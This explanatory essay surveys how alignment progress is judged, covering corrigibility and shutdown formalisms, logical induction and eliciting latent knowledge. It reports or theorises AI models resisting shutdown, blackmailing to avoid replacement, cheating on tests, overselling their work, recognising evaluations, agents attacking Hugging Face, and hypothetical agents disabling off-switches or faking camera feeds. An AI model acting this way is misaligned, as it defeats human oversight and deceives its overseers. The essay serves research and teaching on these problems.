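# How to judge progress in AI alignment research when experts disagree about what counts as success

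## Why alignment research has few agreed tests of success

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, including when a system is more capable than the people checking it. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, calls this technical alignment to distinguish it from the ethical question of which goals a system ought to have. Researchers usually work on separate parts of the problem, or subproblems. One example is getting a system to accept being shut down. If an operator tells an AI assistant to stop halfway through a task, it should stop without finishing the task first or disabling the command. A group can work on this subproblem for years without taking a view on the rest of alignment.

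Qualified people disagree about how far this work has come. Some of them work for the same company and study the same models.

### A disagreement between two colleagues

Evan Hubinger leads the alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Jan Leike leads its Alignment Science team. Hubinger published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in late 2025. Early in 2026, Leike published *Alignment is not solved*, whose subtitle adds that it increasingly looks solvable.

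Leike's optimism rests mostly on what happened during 2025. Developers were scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes, and several early models trained this way lied or cheated on coding tests. He was worried enough to write an internal memo about it, though by his own account later events did not bear it out. Anthropic's best overall measure of alignment is an automated audit in which one AI system puts the model under test into a tempting scenario and tries to draw out bad behaviour, and another grades the transcript. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, did better on this audit than Sonnet 4.5 from September, which did much better than the models released in May. Simple fixes also worked. Adding some targeted training data cut the rate of "agentic misalignment" (such as blackmailing people to avoid replacement) to roughly zero, and it stayed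 there.

Hubinger calls current models pretty well aligned, but he worries that they haven't yet posed the problems that made people expect alignment to be hard. People can still read what today's models do and see whether it is bad, so they can find faults and train them away. The difficulty should start once a system's work is too complex for its overseers to follow. Developers have already found models that behave well in training for the wrong reasons, but this was mostly visible in the models' written reasoning.

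At the start of 2024 he gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that training on text alone would produce a catastrophically misaligned model, and he has since lowered that to between 1 and 5 percent. He gave a 20 to 25 percent chance that heavy training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, would select for systems that seek resources and power. He still finds this danger the most concerning, because developers had done little such training when he wrote.

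Leike agrees with Hubinger that researchers are still working on "easy mode" and that nobody has solved the problem of supervising superhuman systems. But he thinks that instead of solving it themselves, people need to build a model that can. The model would have to do alignment research as well as they do, produce work they can still read, and give them good reason to trust it. Hubinger also likes this plan, but he doubts it will spare people the hard problems. These may turn up while people are still doing much of the research, and aligning the automated researcher might itself require solving some of them. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether trustworthy automated researchers will arrive before systems whose work people can't check, and audit scores for 2025 models provide very little evidence about that.

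Other researchers reject the premise the two men share. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, the organisation's chief scientist, reports that current systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) accepts that alignment is improving, but argues that it is improving too slowly for the rising stakes. Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* shows how widely views differ. It reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, and that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming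 no further progress on alignment. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that the whole exercise is misconceived, because people's intentions conflict and change and so don't define one fixed target.

### Why the decisive evidence is missing

Car makers crash cars to find out whether they are safe. Alignment researchers can't run the equivalent test on a very capable system, because they would have to give it real power and wait to see whether it does serious, possibly irreversible harm. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes the resulting problem as one of showing absence. Most AI research tries to show that a system can do something, and a good demonstration is strong evidence that it can. A safety claim, by contrast, is that the system will not do something under any conditions it is likely to meet.

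A little arithmetic shows how demanding that is. Suppose a system behaves well in *n* independent tests. The highest failure rate *p* still compatible with that record, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which works out at about 3/*n*. Three thousand clean tests therefore leave room for a failure rate of one in a thousand. Commercial aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, and matching that by testing alone would take about three billion clean hours. (Navaie offers the aviation figure only as an analogy, since alignment has no comparable accident statistics and no settled list of ways to fail.)

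Even this assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Neither assumption is safe. Leike reports that his team found a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise evaluations. Removing that data left the model less aware of being tested and less misaligned, so his best guess is that test-awareness explains only a small part of the year's improvement. Hubinger puts more weight on the trend of models getting better at recognising evaluations.

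Researchers can't directly measure the property they care about, so they study proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for it. Examples include automated audits, honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity, and "model organisms", which are models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour. With every proxy, somebody has to judge how much the measurement reveals about a more capable system in the real world.

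Outside checks might narrow the disagreement, but they seem to be rare. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, third-party audit or external red-team study of its central claim. Nine of the ten openly discussed their limitations. Ten papers coded by one person are weak evidence, and the 95 percent interval for the rate of independent checking runs from zero to 28 percent. Still, finding none in ten would be unlikely if the practice were common.

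Real incidents occasionally provide evidence that researchers could not have set out to find. In 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann quotes an investigation by the evaluation group METR, which classed the attack as a misalignment incident. One agent had written that the exploit was outside the intended scope, and that its peers were doing it anyway. This counts against the view that current models are pretty well aligned. But the agent wrote its reasoning in plain text, and Hubinger regards misalignment of that kind as easy to detect. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how well people would cope with a system that hid its reasoning.

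### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

In 2024 Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. As Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) restate the distinction in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a crisp task has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the right answer, while a fuzzy task lacks clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree. A fuzzy task can still be easy. For example, hardly anyone could write down the rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people do it without trouble. The harder cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also unreliable.

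One experiment can contain both kinds of task. In work on weak-to-strong generalisation, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers, to imitate people supervising a system smarter than they are. Suppose the weak model gets 60 percent of questions right, and the strong model would get 80 percent if it were trained on correct answers. Trained on the weak model's answers, the strong model gets 75 percent. It has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the two, so the "performance gap recovered" is 75 percent. Calculating this is a crisp task, and anyone with the data will get the same number.

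Judging how relevant the 75 percent figure is to humans supervising a superhuman system is a fuzzy task. A weak model's mistakes may not resemble a person's, and the researchers had the correct answers throughout the experiment, which supervisors of a superhuman system would lack.

Leike counts this score among the measures that have made progress visible in parts of alignment research. But he also says that his group spent a good part of 2025 on methods for supervising AI on hard fuzzy tasks, didn't make much progress, and doesn't really understand why. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) had already suggested that supervising an agent smarter than oneself and supervising an agent on hard tasks are in some sense the same problem. If he is right, fuzzy tasks are close to the centre of alignment, and better benchmarks won't eliminate them.

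### Three questions inside one verdict

When an expert calls a result "real progress on shutdown", the verdict usually mixes answers to three different questions:

- Does the subproblem matter? Would solving it make advanced AI systems much safer?
- Is the result correct? Does the proof hold, or does the experiment show what its authors report?
- Does the result solve the subproblem, or only an easier relative of it?

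An invented case shows how the answers can differ. A group trains a model to stop when told to, then tests it on 2,000 simulated office tasks, sending a stop command at a random moment in each. Before the training, the model stopped 83 percent of the time, and now it stops every time. Two experts, Ines and Tomasz, rerun the code and get the same figures, so they agree that the result is correct.

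Ines thinks shutdown is one of the most important subproblems in the field, but she doesn't think the group has solved it, because a simulated office task gives a model little reason to resist. Tomasz thinks the group did solve the subproblem it set itself. He doesn't care much, because he fears failures in which nobody notices anything wrong, and so nobody sends the shutdown command.

Ines and Tomasz might both rate the work four out of ten, but for different reasons. Ines might change her rating after a test in which the model had to give up something it had been trained to pursue in order to stop. That test wouldn't change Tomasz's rating, because he would want an argument that operators will notice dangerous behaviour in time.

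Separating these three questions makes the real disagreements clearer. Hubinger and Leike both accept that the 2025 audit scores record a real improvement, and both deny that it solves the problem of supervising superhuman systems. They disagree about how much it matters for people to work on that problem directly now. Greenblatt disputes the claim that current models are well aligned, so his objection is about correctness. Großmann's objection comes before all three questions. He points out that if nobody fixes the intended goal in advance, almost any bad outcome can later count as "unintended", and a result then has no definite subproblem to solve.

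Of the three, correctness is the one that experts can often settle by checking, but Dung gives two reasons why values enter even there. First, calling a model harmless is partly a value judgement. He notes that one standard paper on training models with human feedback left "helpful" and "harmless" undefined, for hired raters to interpret. Second, a researcher has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on whether it would be worse to accept a method that fails or reject one that works. Someone who expects a false "safe" to end in catastrophe will ask for far more evidence than someone who mainly fears wasting a useful method. They can read the same data, make no errors, and still disagree about whether it establishes the claim.

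### Kuhn and fields without a paradigm

People in alignment often explain the lack of agreed tests by calling their field "pre-paradigmatic", a term that comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that researchers in a mature science share a paradigm, a body of accepted achievements, concepts and methods from which they learn what counts as a puzzle and what counts as solving one. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools build from different foundations and can't settle their disputes by a common standard, because they disagree about the standard too. (Kuhn later listed criteria that scientists broadly share when they choose between theories, such as accuracy and simplicity, but he thought scientists weigh them differently.) On this view, alignment lacks agreed tests because it is a young field.

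This description is disputed. Dung argues that at least some empirical alignment research already looks like an ordinary science, because its researchers study a common set of techniques, make general causal claims about them and build on one another's results. For instance, one group trained models to misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt, and showed that standard alignment techniques sometimes failed to remove the behaviour. Other researchers can check and extend that finding. Dung's argument doesn't cover mathematical or conceptual alignment work, and he thinks it unclear whether even the empirical work has a single subject matter.

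Kuhn's account may also be a poor fit for alignment. He was describing sciences that try to explain nature, where a school that picks the wrong standards can spend decades finding out. Alignment has a practical aim and possibly not much time. If its researchers all agreed on one set of tests next year, they would have a paradigm in something like Kuhn's sense, but the tests might still measure the wrong thing. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* defines success partly as people being able to gain a significant share of the benefits of superintelligent AI agents, which nobody can check until such agents exist.

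## Writing the success criteria down before the attempt

Writing down what would count as success before anyone has a solution to defend helps keep the verdict from changing with the judge's mood. Much of the theoretical work on alignment follows this approach. Researchers list the conditions a solution must meet, first in ordinary words and then precisely enough for a proof or a test. They try to show that some proposal meets the conditions, or that no proposal could. Then they reconsider whether the conditions were right.

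The second step can already go wrong. "The assistant stops when told to" might become "in each of 2,000 simulated tasks, the assistant takes no action after the stop command". Anyone can check the second version, but an assistant that had copied itself to another computer before the command arrived would pass, and whoever wrote the first version would object to that.

### Logical induction

The method's clearest success is on a problem that sounds remote from AI safety, which is how confident a reasoner should be in a mathematical claim that nobody has yet proved or refuted. For example, someone who hasn't computed the 87,653rd digit of π would sensibly give a probability of about 10 percent to the claim that it is a 7. This is inconsistent with standard probability theory. If the claim is true, it follows from any other truth, including 1 + 1 = 2, and a conclusion can't be less probable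 than a statement that implies it. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI, wanted a theory of how to reason with limited time to think. They had in mind AI systems that must reason about themselves or about programs too long to run. They admitted that it wasn't clear what would count as a satisfactory solution, so they collected 17 conditions that good reasoning about unproved claims should meet, many of them from philosophers and mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s. For example, a computer should be able to carry out the method. About 30 percent of the claims it gives a 30 percent probability should turn out true. A reasoner using it should also expect its future beliefs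 to be more accurate than its present ones.

Even before anyone had an algorithm, the list showed that a promise to meet all 17 criteria would be impossible to keep. No method can meet these three together: it is computable, its beliefs are logically consistent in the limit, and its confidence in a general law approaches certainty as it is given more of the law's instances.

Their solution treats beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 percent. Proofs arrive day by day, and traders buy or sell shares at the current prices. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit, where "possible" means compatible with everything proved so far. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable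 trader exploits the market. Here "efficiently" means that the time a trader needs to choose its trades on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter treatment of the same idea, notes that this choice isn't crucial.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. The proof arrives on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, all of which it could still lose because the statement is unproved. On day 10 it holds ten shares that cost $5 and are worth $10. If the price never moves, the trader is $500 ahead after 1,000 days without ever having risked more than $4.50, so this market fails the criterion.

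The market could stop that particular loss by raising the price after the proof, but other traders force it to raise prices earlier. For example, on each day *n* the market might have to price a new sentence of the form "1 + 1 + … + 1 is even", with *n* ones. A trader that has noticed these are true exactly when *n* is even can buy the true ones whenever they cost less than 95 cents. If it waits for old bets to pay out before placing new ones, it risks very little and gains at least 5 cents each time. A market that satisfies the criterion must therefore learn to price the true sentences close to $1 before they are proved.

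Traders can also profit without knowing what is true. Suppose someone proves that at least one of two sentences is true, but neither can be proved separately. If their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, ten of each cost $5 and must be worth at least $10. So the prices have to be consistent with each other even for questions that no proof will resolve. And if the digits of π look random to every efficient trader, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" has to end up near 10 cents, because a trader could make money on average from any other price.

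All this depends on a technical condition that Garrabrant and colleagues imposed, which is that each trader's strategy must change continuously with the price. Without it, a sentence such as "this sentence costs less than 50 cents today" could have no stable price, because traders could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any price from 50 cents up. With continuity, there is a price between those at which a trader buys and sells where the trader does neither. Their algorithm searches for such prices every day, for a growing number of traders at once. They proved that it works regardless of where the proofs come from.

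Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to meet only two of the 17 conditions, that it be computable and that no efficient trader can exploit it. Ten more followed as theorems. This is much better evidence for the algorithm than if they had tuned it to satisfy all twelve one at a time, for roughly the same reason that a theory gets more credit for predicting a result than for being adjusted to fit it. The evidence is imperfect because the same people compiled the list and published it with the solution. But many of the conditions were decades old, which limits how far anyone could have chosen them to suit the algorithm.

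The algorithm fails to meet three conditions: the one about general laws, practical efficiency, and the ability to direct its thinking towards the claims that matter for a decision. It is unclear whether it meets two others: giving sensible answers to questions such as "what would follow if this theorem were false?", and giving a new theory credit for explaining old evidence. The paper calls the running time "abysmal", and no computation can determine in advance how long the good properties will take to appear. The algorithm's designers didn't intend it for practical use. They hoped that approximations would one day be useful, just as practical methods for combining predictions resemble an ideal method that no computer could run.

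The paper showed that a computable reasoner can satisfy this criterion and that many results follow from it. Reviewers and funders had to judge for themselves whether that makes any AI system safer.

### The shutdown problem and utility indifference

With shutdown, the conditions are easier to state and much harder to meet. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. That includes tolerating changes to its goals, not deceiving its programmers, and repairing safety measures that break. As a first step they studied one crude form of correction, a shutdown button. They modelled the system as an agent with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and assumed that the agent takes whichever action has the highest expected number. They wanted a utility function with these properties:

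1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, or new versions of itself, only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious approach, giving the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the button and a reward for shutting down if somebody does, can lead it to interfere with the button. Say normal work is worth 10, shutting down is worth 4, and the operators have a 50 percent chance of pressing the button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If it can disable the button and lose only 1 by doing so, it gets 9 for certain, so it disables the button. If the reward for shutdown is 16 instead, the agent presses the button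 itself, because that is worth 16 and leaving the button alone is worth 13. If it couldn't reach the button, it might do something alarming so that people would press it.

Setting both values to 10 would work here, but only until the agent's prospects changed. Armstrong (2010) had suggested a more durable arrangement in *Utility indifference*. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person, but if it were indifferent to the explosion, it would have no reason to try.

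Soares and colleagues turned this into a formula. The agent takes a first action *a*₁, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a second action. Let *U*ₙ be its normal utility and *U*ₛ a utility that rewards shutting down. The combined utility is

*U* = *U*ₙ, if nobody presses the button;

*U* = *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*₁), if somebody does,

where *f*(*a*₁) = E[*U*ₙ | not pressed; *a*₁] − E[*U*ₛ | pressed; *a*₁].

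The correction *f* is the utility the agent expected if nobody pressed the button, minus the utility it expected from shutting down. With the numbers above, *f* = 10 − 4 = 6, so a press is worth 4 + 6 = 10, the same as no press. If disabling the button would lower the agent's expected utility without a press by 1, to 9, the correction would drop to 5, and the agent would get 9 in either case. It therefore does better to leave the button alone. If somebody does press it, the agent's first action has already fixed the correction, so the agent can only maximise *U*ₛ, and it shuts down.

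This meets the first condition, and the fifth on a suitable reading, but it fails the fourth. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines respond to the shutdown button lowers its utility by only 0.1, from 10 to 9.9. If the agent skips this step and someone presses the button, the machines keep running, an outcome worth −1,000 under *U*ₛ. But the correction then becomes 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so the total is still 10. The agent therefore leaves the machines without an off switch, however bad the consequences would be.

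The second and third conditions also fail. Since a press and no press are always worth the same, the agent rates each first action by the utility it would expect if nobody pressed the button. Suppose its normal utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so it expects 10. It therefore builds the arm, and for the same reason it would remove any device that pressed the button after heads.

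The paper proves that its agent won't give up anything, however small, just to change the chance that the button is pressed. That is a natural way to make the second and third conditions precise. But the agent still manipulates the button by tying the press to bad news, which the theorem doesn't cover.

They had doubts about the list as well. The fourth and fifth conditions conflict over how much effort an agent should divert from its normal work to make its creations obey the button. If the agent gave this absolute priority, it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. "Shut down" also needs a definition. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people by dropping the controls at once, and taking the building down safely might require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

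### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

Nearly a decade later, *The shutdown problem*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), used a shorter list that dropped the condition about other agents. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley then proved three theorems about why these conditions are hard to meet together, without relying on Soares and colleagues' assumption that the agent maximises expected utility.

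His first theorem is that an agent with a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press accordingly. The second suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. The third is that an agent that cares enough about the future to be useful will make sacrifices now to control the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice.

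Each theorem rests on explicit conditions, and an agent that doesn't interfere with the button must violate at least one of them. Thornley proposes that researchers take the conditions one by one and ask whether they could train a useful agent to violate each, and whether doing so would help. On a first look, he found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes.

Thornley proposes giving up the assumption that, for any two outcomes, an agent must either prefer one or be exactly indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a job in Leeds and a job in Lisbon may have no preference. If she were exactly indifferent, another £50 a year in Leeds would decide it, but it probably wouldn't change anything. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. Thornley wants agents to have such gaps between futures of different lengths. An agent like this prefers a good hour of operation to a bad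 hour, but has no preference between one hour and ten, so it gains nothing by delaying its shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by other researchers, also uses incomplete preferences. It adds the condition that an agent's preferences between its ordinary options must not depend on its preferences about shutdown, or vice versa.

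*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained small agents to behave in this way. The agents move around a grid collecting coins, and can press a button that makes the game longer. The experimenters score each agent on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible game lengths, and is calculated as −Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*) over the lengths *l*. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects as a fraction of the most it could have collected in a game of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

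Thorstad thinks an agent can get a perfect usefulness score and still collect far fewer coins than it could have. Suppose the short game offers 1 coin and the long game offers 100. An agent that picks each length half the time and collects every coin scores perfectly on neutrality and usefulness, but averages 50.5 coins. An agent that always chose the long game would collect 100. Adding coins to the long game can make the gap as large as you like. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure of usefulness doesn't quite match the everyday meaning. Some of the loss is also intended, because an agent that always chose the longer game would have a reason to resist shutdown. But a developer who loses half the coins may well say that the agent isn't pursuing its goals competently, in which case the experiment has reached the required score without showing the competence the score was meant to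 measure.

Thorstad also disputes what the first theorem implies about danger. He accepts the proof but rejects one of its assumptions, that the agent cares only about the final outcome and not about whether it tampered with the button to get there. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting it has picked up but would rather drop it once he tells it to. An AI that cared about what people want could likewise come to prefer shutting down once asked. The operator's worry would also be evidence to the AI that carrying on may end badly.

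He therefore rewrites the list. When its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, his agent must shut down on request and must not obstruct such requests. He drops the ban on the agent causing its own shutdown, because an agent about to do something catastrophic might be right to encourage its own shutdown.

Thornley had partly answered this by arguing that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering with its button. Thorstad replies that nobody needs to train that specific dislike unless the agent is already willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. But the shutdown button was supposed to be a safeguard in case alignment fails, and alignment has at least partly succeeded if an agent takes human wishes seriously. Their disagreement depends on how badly an agent's values could turn out. Thorstad's assumption holds and the theorem is much less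 worrying if training reliably produces some real concern for what people want, but if it may produce none, Thornley is right to want a button that works anyway.

It is also difficult to establish what the conditions mean in experiments on existing models. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. With an instruction to comply in the prompt, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A more forceful instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 2 percent. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that telling three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, by carrying on to the next task, eliminated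 the resistance.

Whether the original models broke the first condition depends on what counts as pressing the button, which can't be determined from the percentages. The models had orders to finish a task and a notice that something would interrupt it. People who count the notice as pressing the button will say the models broke the condition, while people who think the button requires a clear order will say the first version of the experiment never pressed it.

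### When a proposal comes with a proof

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi goes further than Thornley and claims provable corrigibility. He draws on earlier work that models the off switch as a game between a person and a machine. What such a proof establishes depends on how it defines "corrigible" and what it assumes. Soares and colleagues included honesty and the repair of broken safety measures in their definition. Thornley asks only about shutdown, and Thorstad only about shutdown when a catastrophe is coming. A proof that used the narrowest definition would not establish corrigibility in the wider senses. As for assumptions, Soares and colleagues assumed that someone could already write down a utility function for safe shutdown, which they called unrealistic.

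Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, has written frankly about how a formal definition can go wrong. Soares and colleagues tried to fit a shutdown button to an agent with some other goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes dropping the other goal and making the AI's overriding objective to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it. An agent with no competing goal would have much less reason to resist correction.

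Harms had also tried to write this objective as a formula. The idea was to measure a person's power by how much better things go, by some set of values, when the person's actions express those values than when they express others. In simplified form, the AI maximises the average of

*v*(*f*(*v*′, *v*)) − *v*(*f*(*v*′, *v*′))

where *v* and *v*′ are two sets of values drawn at random. *f*(*x*, *y*) is what the AI brings about when the person really has values *x* and acts as if they had values *y*, and *v*(…) is how good the result is according to *v*. The first term should reward the AI for doing what the person's actions ask for. The second was meant to provide a baseline, so that a powerless person would score zero.

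Later in 2025 Harms announced that an AI maximising this quantity would ruin the universe. To see why, suppose people are equally likely to want tea or coffee. The drink they want is worth 10, the other drink is worth 0, and a ruined world is worth −100 to everyone. An obedient AI serves whatever the person asks for. When *v* and *v*′ are the same, the two terms cancel. When they differ, the first term is 10 and the second is 0, so the average across both cases is 5.

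A second AI could serve the requested drink when it isn't what the person really wants, and ruin the world when it is. When *v* and *v*′ are the same, the terms still cancel, because both describe a ruined world. When they differ, the first term is 10 and the second is −100, so subtracting gives 110. The average is 55. The second AI therefore scores much higher than the first, even though it would almost always ruin the world in real life, where people mostly ask for what they want.

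Harms blamed the minus sign. Without the second term, the obedient AI scores 10 and the destructive one scores −45, so the obedient AI ranks higher, as it should. But he wasn't satisfied with that repair either. Power helps with most of the things people might want, so if a person's instructions were ambiguous, the AI might gather power for itself until they became clearer. He therefore withdrew the formula, though he kept the proposal.

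He also became more doubtful about the plan for getting there. He had hoped that a nearly corrigible AI would help its developers find and fix its remaining faults. He now thinks that a small change to a system can change its corrigibility a lot, and that developers without a much better theory of how minds work will stop seeing problems long before the problems are gone. Jeremy Gillen, whose criticisms had prompted some of these doubts, argues against Harms in *AI corrigibility debate*, a recorded discussion between the two. Gillen doubts that aiming only at corrigibility would make a superintelligent system behave better on an early attempt. There is little evidence that might settle the disagreement. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms said that essentially nobody had tested the idea, either with benchmarks or by training a model.

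### What a disputed list is good for

These cases show that a proposal can fail to solve the problem people cared about even when a proof establishes beyond reasonable doubt that it meets its stated conditions. The conditions may be wrong or incomplete, or the formal version may be weaker than the words it replaced. Of the three questions about Ines's and Tomasz's verdicts, the proof settles whether the result is correct, but not whether it solves the subproblem or whether the subproblem matters.

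To some extent the list only moves the argument, but it also makes the disagreement easier to locate. Before 2015, a person who doubted that an AI would accept shutdown and a person who didn't could have argued for a long time without finding out where they differed. Now they can point to a numbered condition. Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) challenges the third one. It proposes an AI that wants to be shut down, so that if it ever escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of hurting people. Soares and colleagues had objected in advance that such an AI might threaten or manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson reply that an AI with access to its own off switch would simply use it. Thorstad drops the same condition because of quite different worries. All of them can agree on what the proofs show while disagreeing about this condition.

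Precision also makes it possible to find mistakes. The phrase "empower people to correct the AI" is too vague for anyone to have worked out that it would lead to a ruined universe, but the formula was precise enough for people to find its error.

Finding the problem still took a while. By Harms's account, none of the other researchers who read his work seem to have noticed it, though few had examined the mathematics closely. He found it himself when somebody asked him to work through a toy example.

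## Testing a proposal by searching for a counterexample

Harms found the flaw in his formula by working through a toy example. Some researchers judge proposals mainly this way, trying to describe a specific situation in which an idea would fail rather than asking whether it sounds promising. This is useful when experts disagree, because people who share few assumptions can often check a counterexample even if none of them would have found it.

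### Christiano's method

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, set out the procedure in *My research methodology* (2021). He thinks of an algorithm for training an AI system, then tries to tell a plausible story in which the trained system strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds such a story, he revises the algorithm or looks for another. If he can't, he fills in more of the algorithm's details, because a concrete algorithm is easier to break than a vague one. He also rejects algorithms that are safe but uncompetitive, meaning that developers who used them would fall behind those who didn't.

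One of Christiano's examples begins with a simple design. An AI predicts what its cameras would show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI learns to choose plans that lead to highly rated ones. If the AI comes to understand the world better than the raters do, it might find a plan that changes some configuration files, opens a security hole nobody notices, and sends an innocent-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. The attacker then feeds the cameras fake scenes that look better than any real future, so this plan gets the best rating. Christiano doesn't know whether or when this would happen, but he can't rule it out, so he keeps looking for a better design.

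Under the worst-case standard, a proposal fails if there is any plausible counterexample to it, however unlikely. A proposal meets the typical-case standard if it will probably work. Suppose a training method would be safe in 97 percent of the ways that neural networks might turn out to learn. It does very well by the typical-case standard but fails the worst-case standard once somebody describes one of the other 3 percent.

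Christiano has practical reasons for being so strict. Thinking of one failure is often quicker than finding out how real systems behave, and researchers can use extreme toy cases that are easy to reason about. An algorithm that passed would have a good chance of working even if people's forecasts about future AI were wrong. In 2021 he estimated a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding an approach for which he and others couldn't think of a plausible failure. Even if they found such an approach, he expected a lot of experimental work to follow.

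Counterexamples need checking too. Christiano once objected to a proposal by imagining an AI that predicted everything, including human behaviour, by simulating atoms. He then realised that a computer can't run a detailed physical simulation of a situation that includes the computer itself. His counterexample was therefore inconsistent and didn't rule out the proposal. But he soon found that an AI could cause the same problem with a coarser model of the world, as long as people found that model alien.

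It is less clear when a failure story is strong enough to justify abandoning a proposal. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked Christiano this about iterated amplification, a plan in which AI assistants help people evaluate the work of other AIs. Shah recalled that people had raised hard cases around 2016, such as supervising a translation when you know only one of the two languages. He thought Christiano's later argument against the plan was largely a clearer version of that objection. Christiano replied that he could probably always have told a failure story for every version of the plan, but that until mid-2017 he had thought something like it might work without many big changes. So he didn't treat every counterexample as a reason to stop, even though his method sets a low bar for counterexamples.

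### The vault and the reporter

ARC applied the method to a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The aim is to train an AI system to answer straightforward questions honestly when it has the information to do so.

In one thought experiment, people use a camera to watch a diamond on a pedestal in a guarded vault. They train an AI model, the *predictor*, to forecast what the camera will show next. A thief puts a screen playing a film of the diamond in front of the camera, then steals the real diamond. The predictor may represent the screen and the theft internally, because information about the screen helps it forecast the video, but its forecast shows only the diamond.

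One remedy is to train a second model, the *reporter*, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The trainers can check the answers only when they know the truth, and two very different reporters would pass every check. A *direct translator* would put the predictor's information into human terms. A *human simulator* would predict what a person watching the video would believe and give that as its answer. The two give the same answers whenever people judge the situation correctly, but people need the reporter for cases where someone has tampered with what the camera shows, and in those cases the answers differ.

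ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* makes this a worst-case problem by listing unfavourable features the world might have. For example, the predictor's way of representing the world could be so unlike a person's that translating it takes an enormous amount of computation, while simulating a human viewer takes comparatively little. Training that favours simple, fast solutions would then produce the simulator. ARC suspected that better training data couldn't fix this, and that trainers would need to reward or penalise something about the model's internal structure.

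### Three versions of one idea

A natural idea is to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, because the two reporters respond differently to hidden events. Suppose two cases have identical video, but the diamond is safe in the first and a thief has put a screen over the lens in the second. The human simulator outputs "yes" both times, while the direct translator outputs "yes" and then "no".

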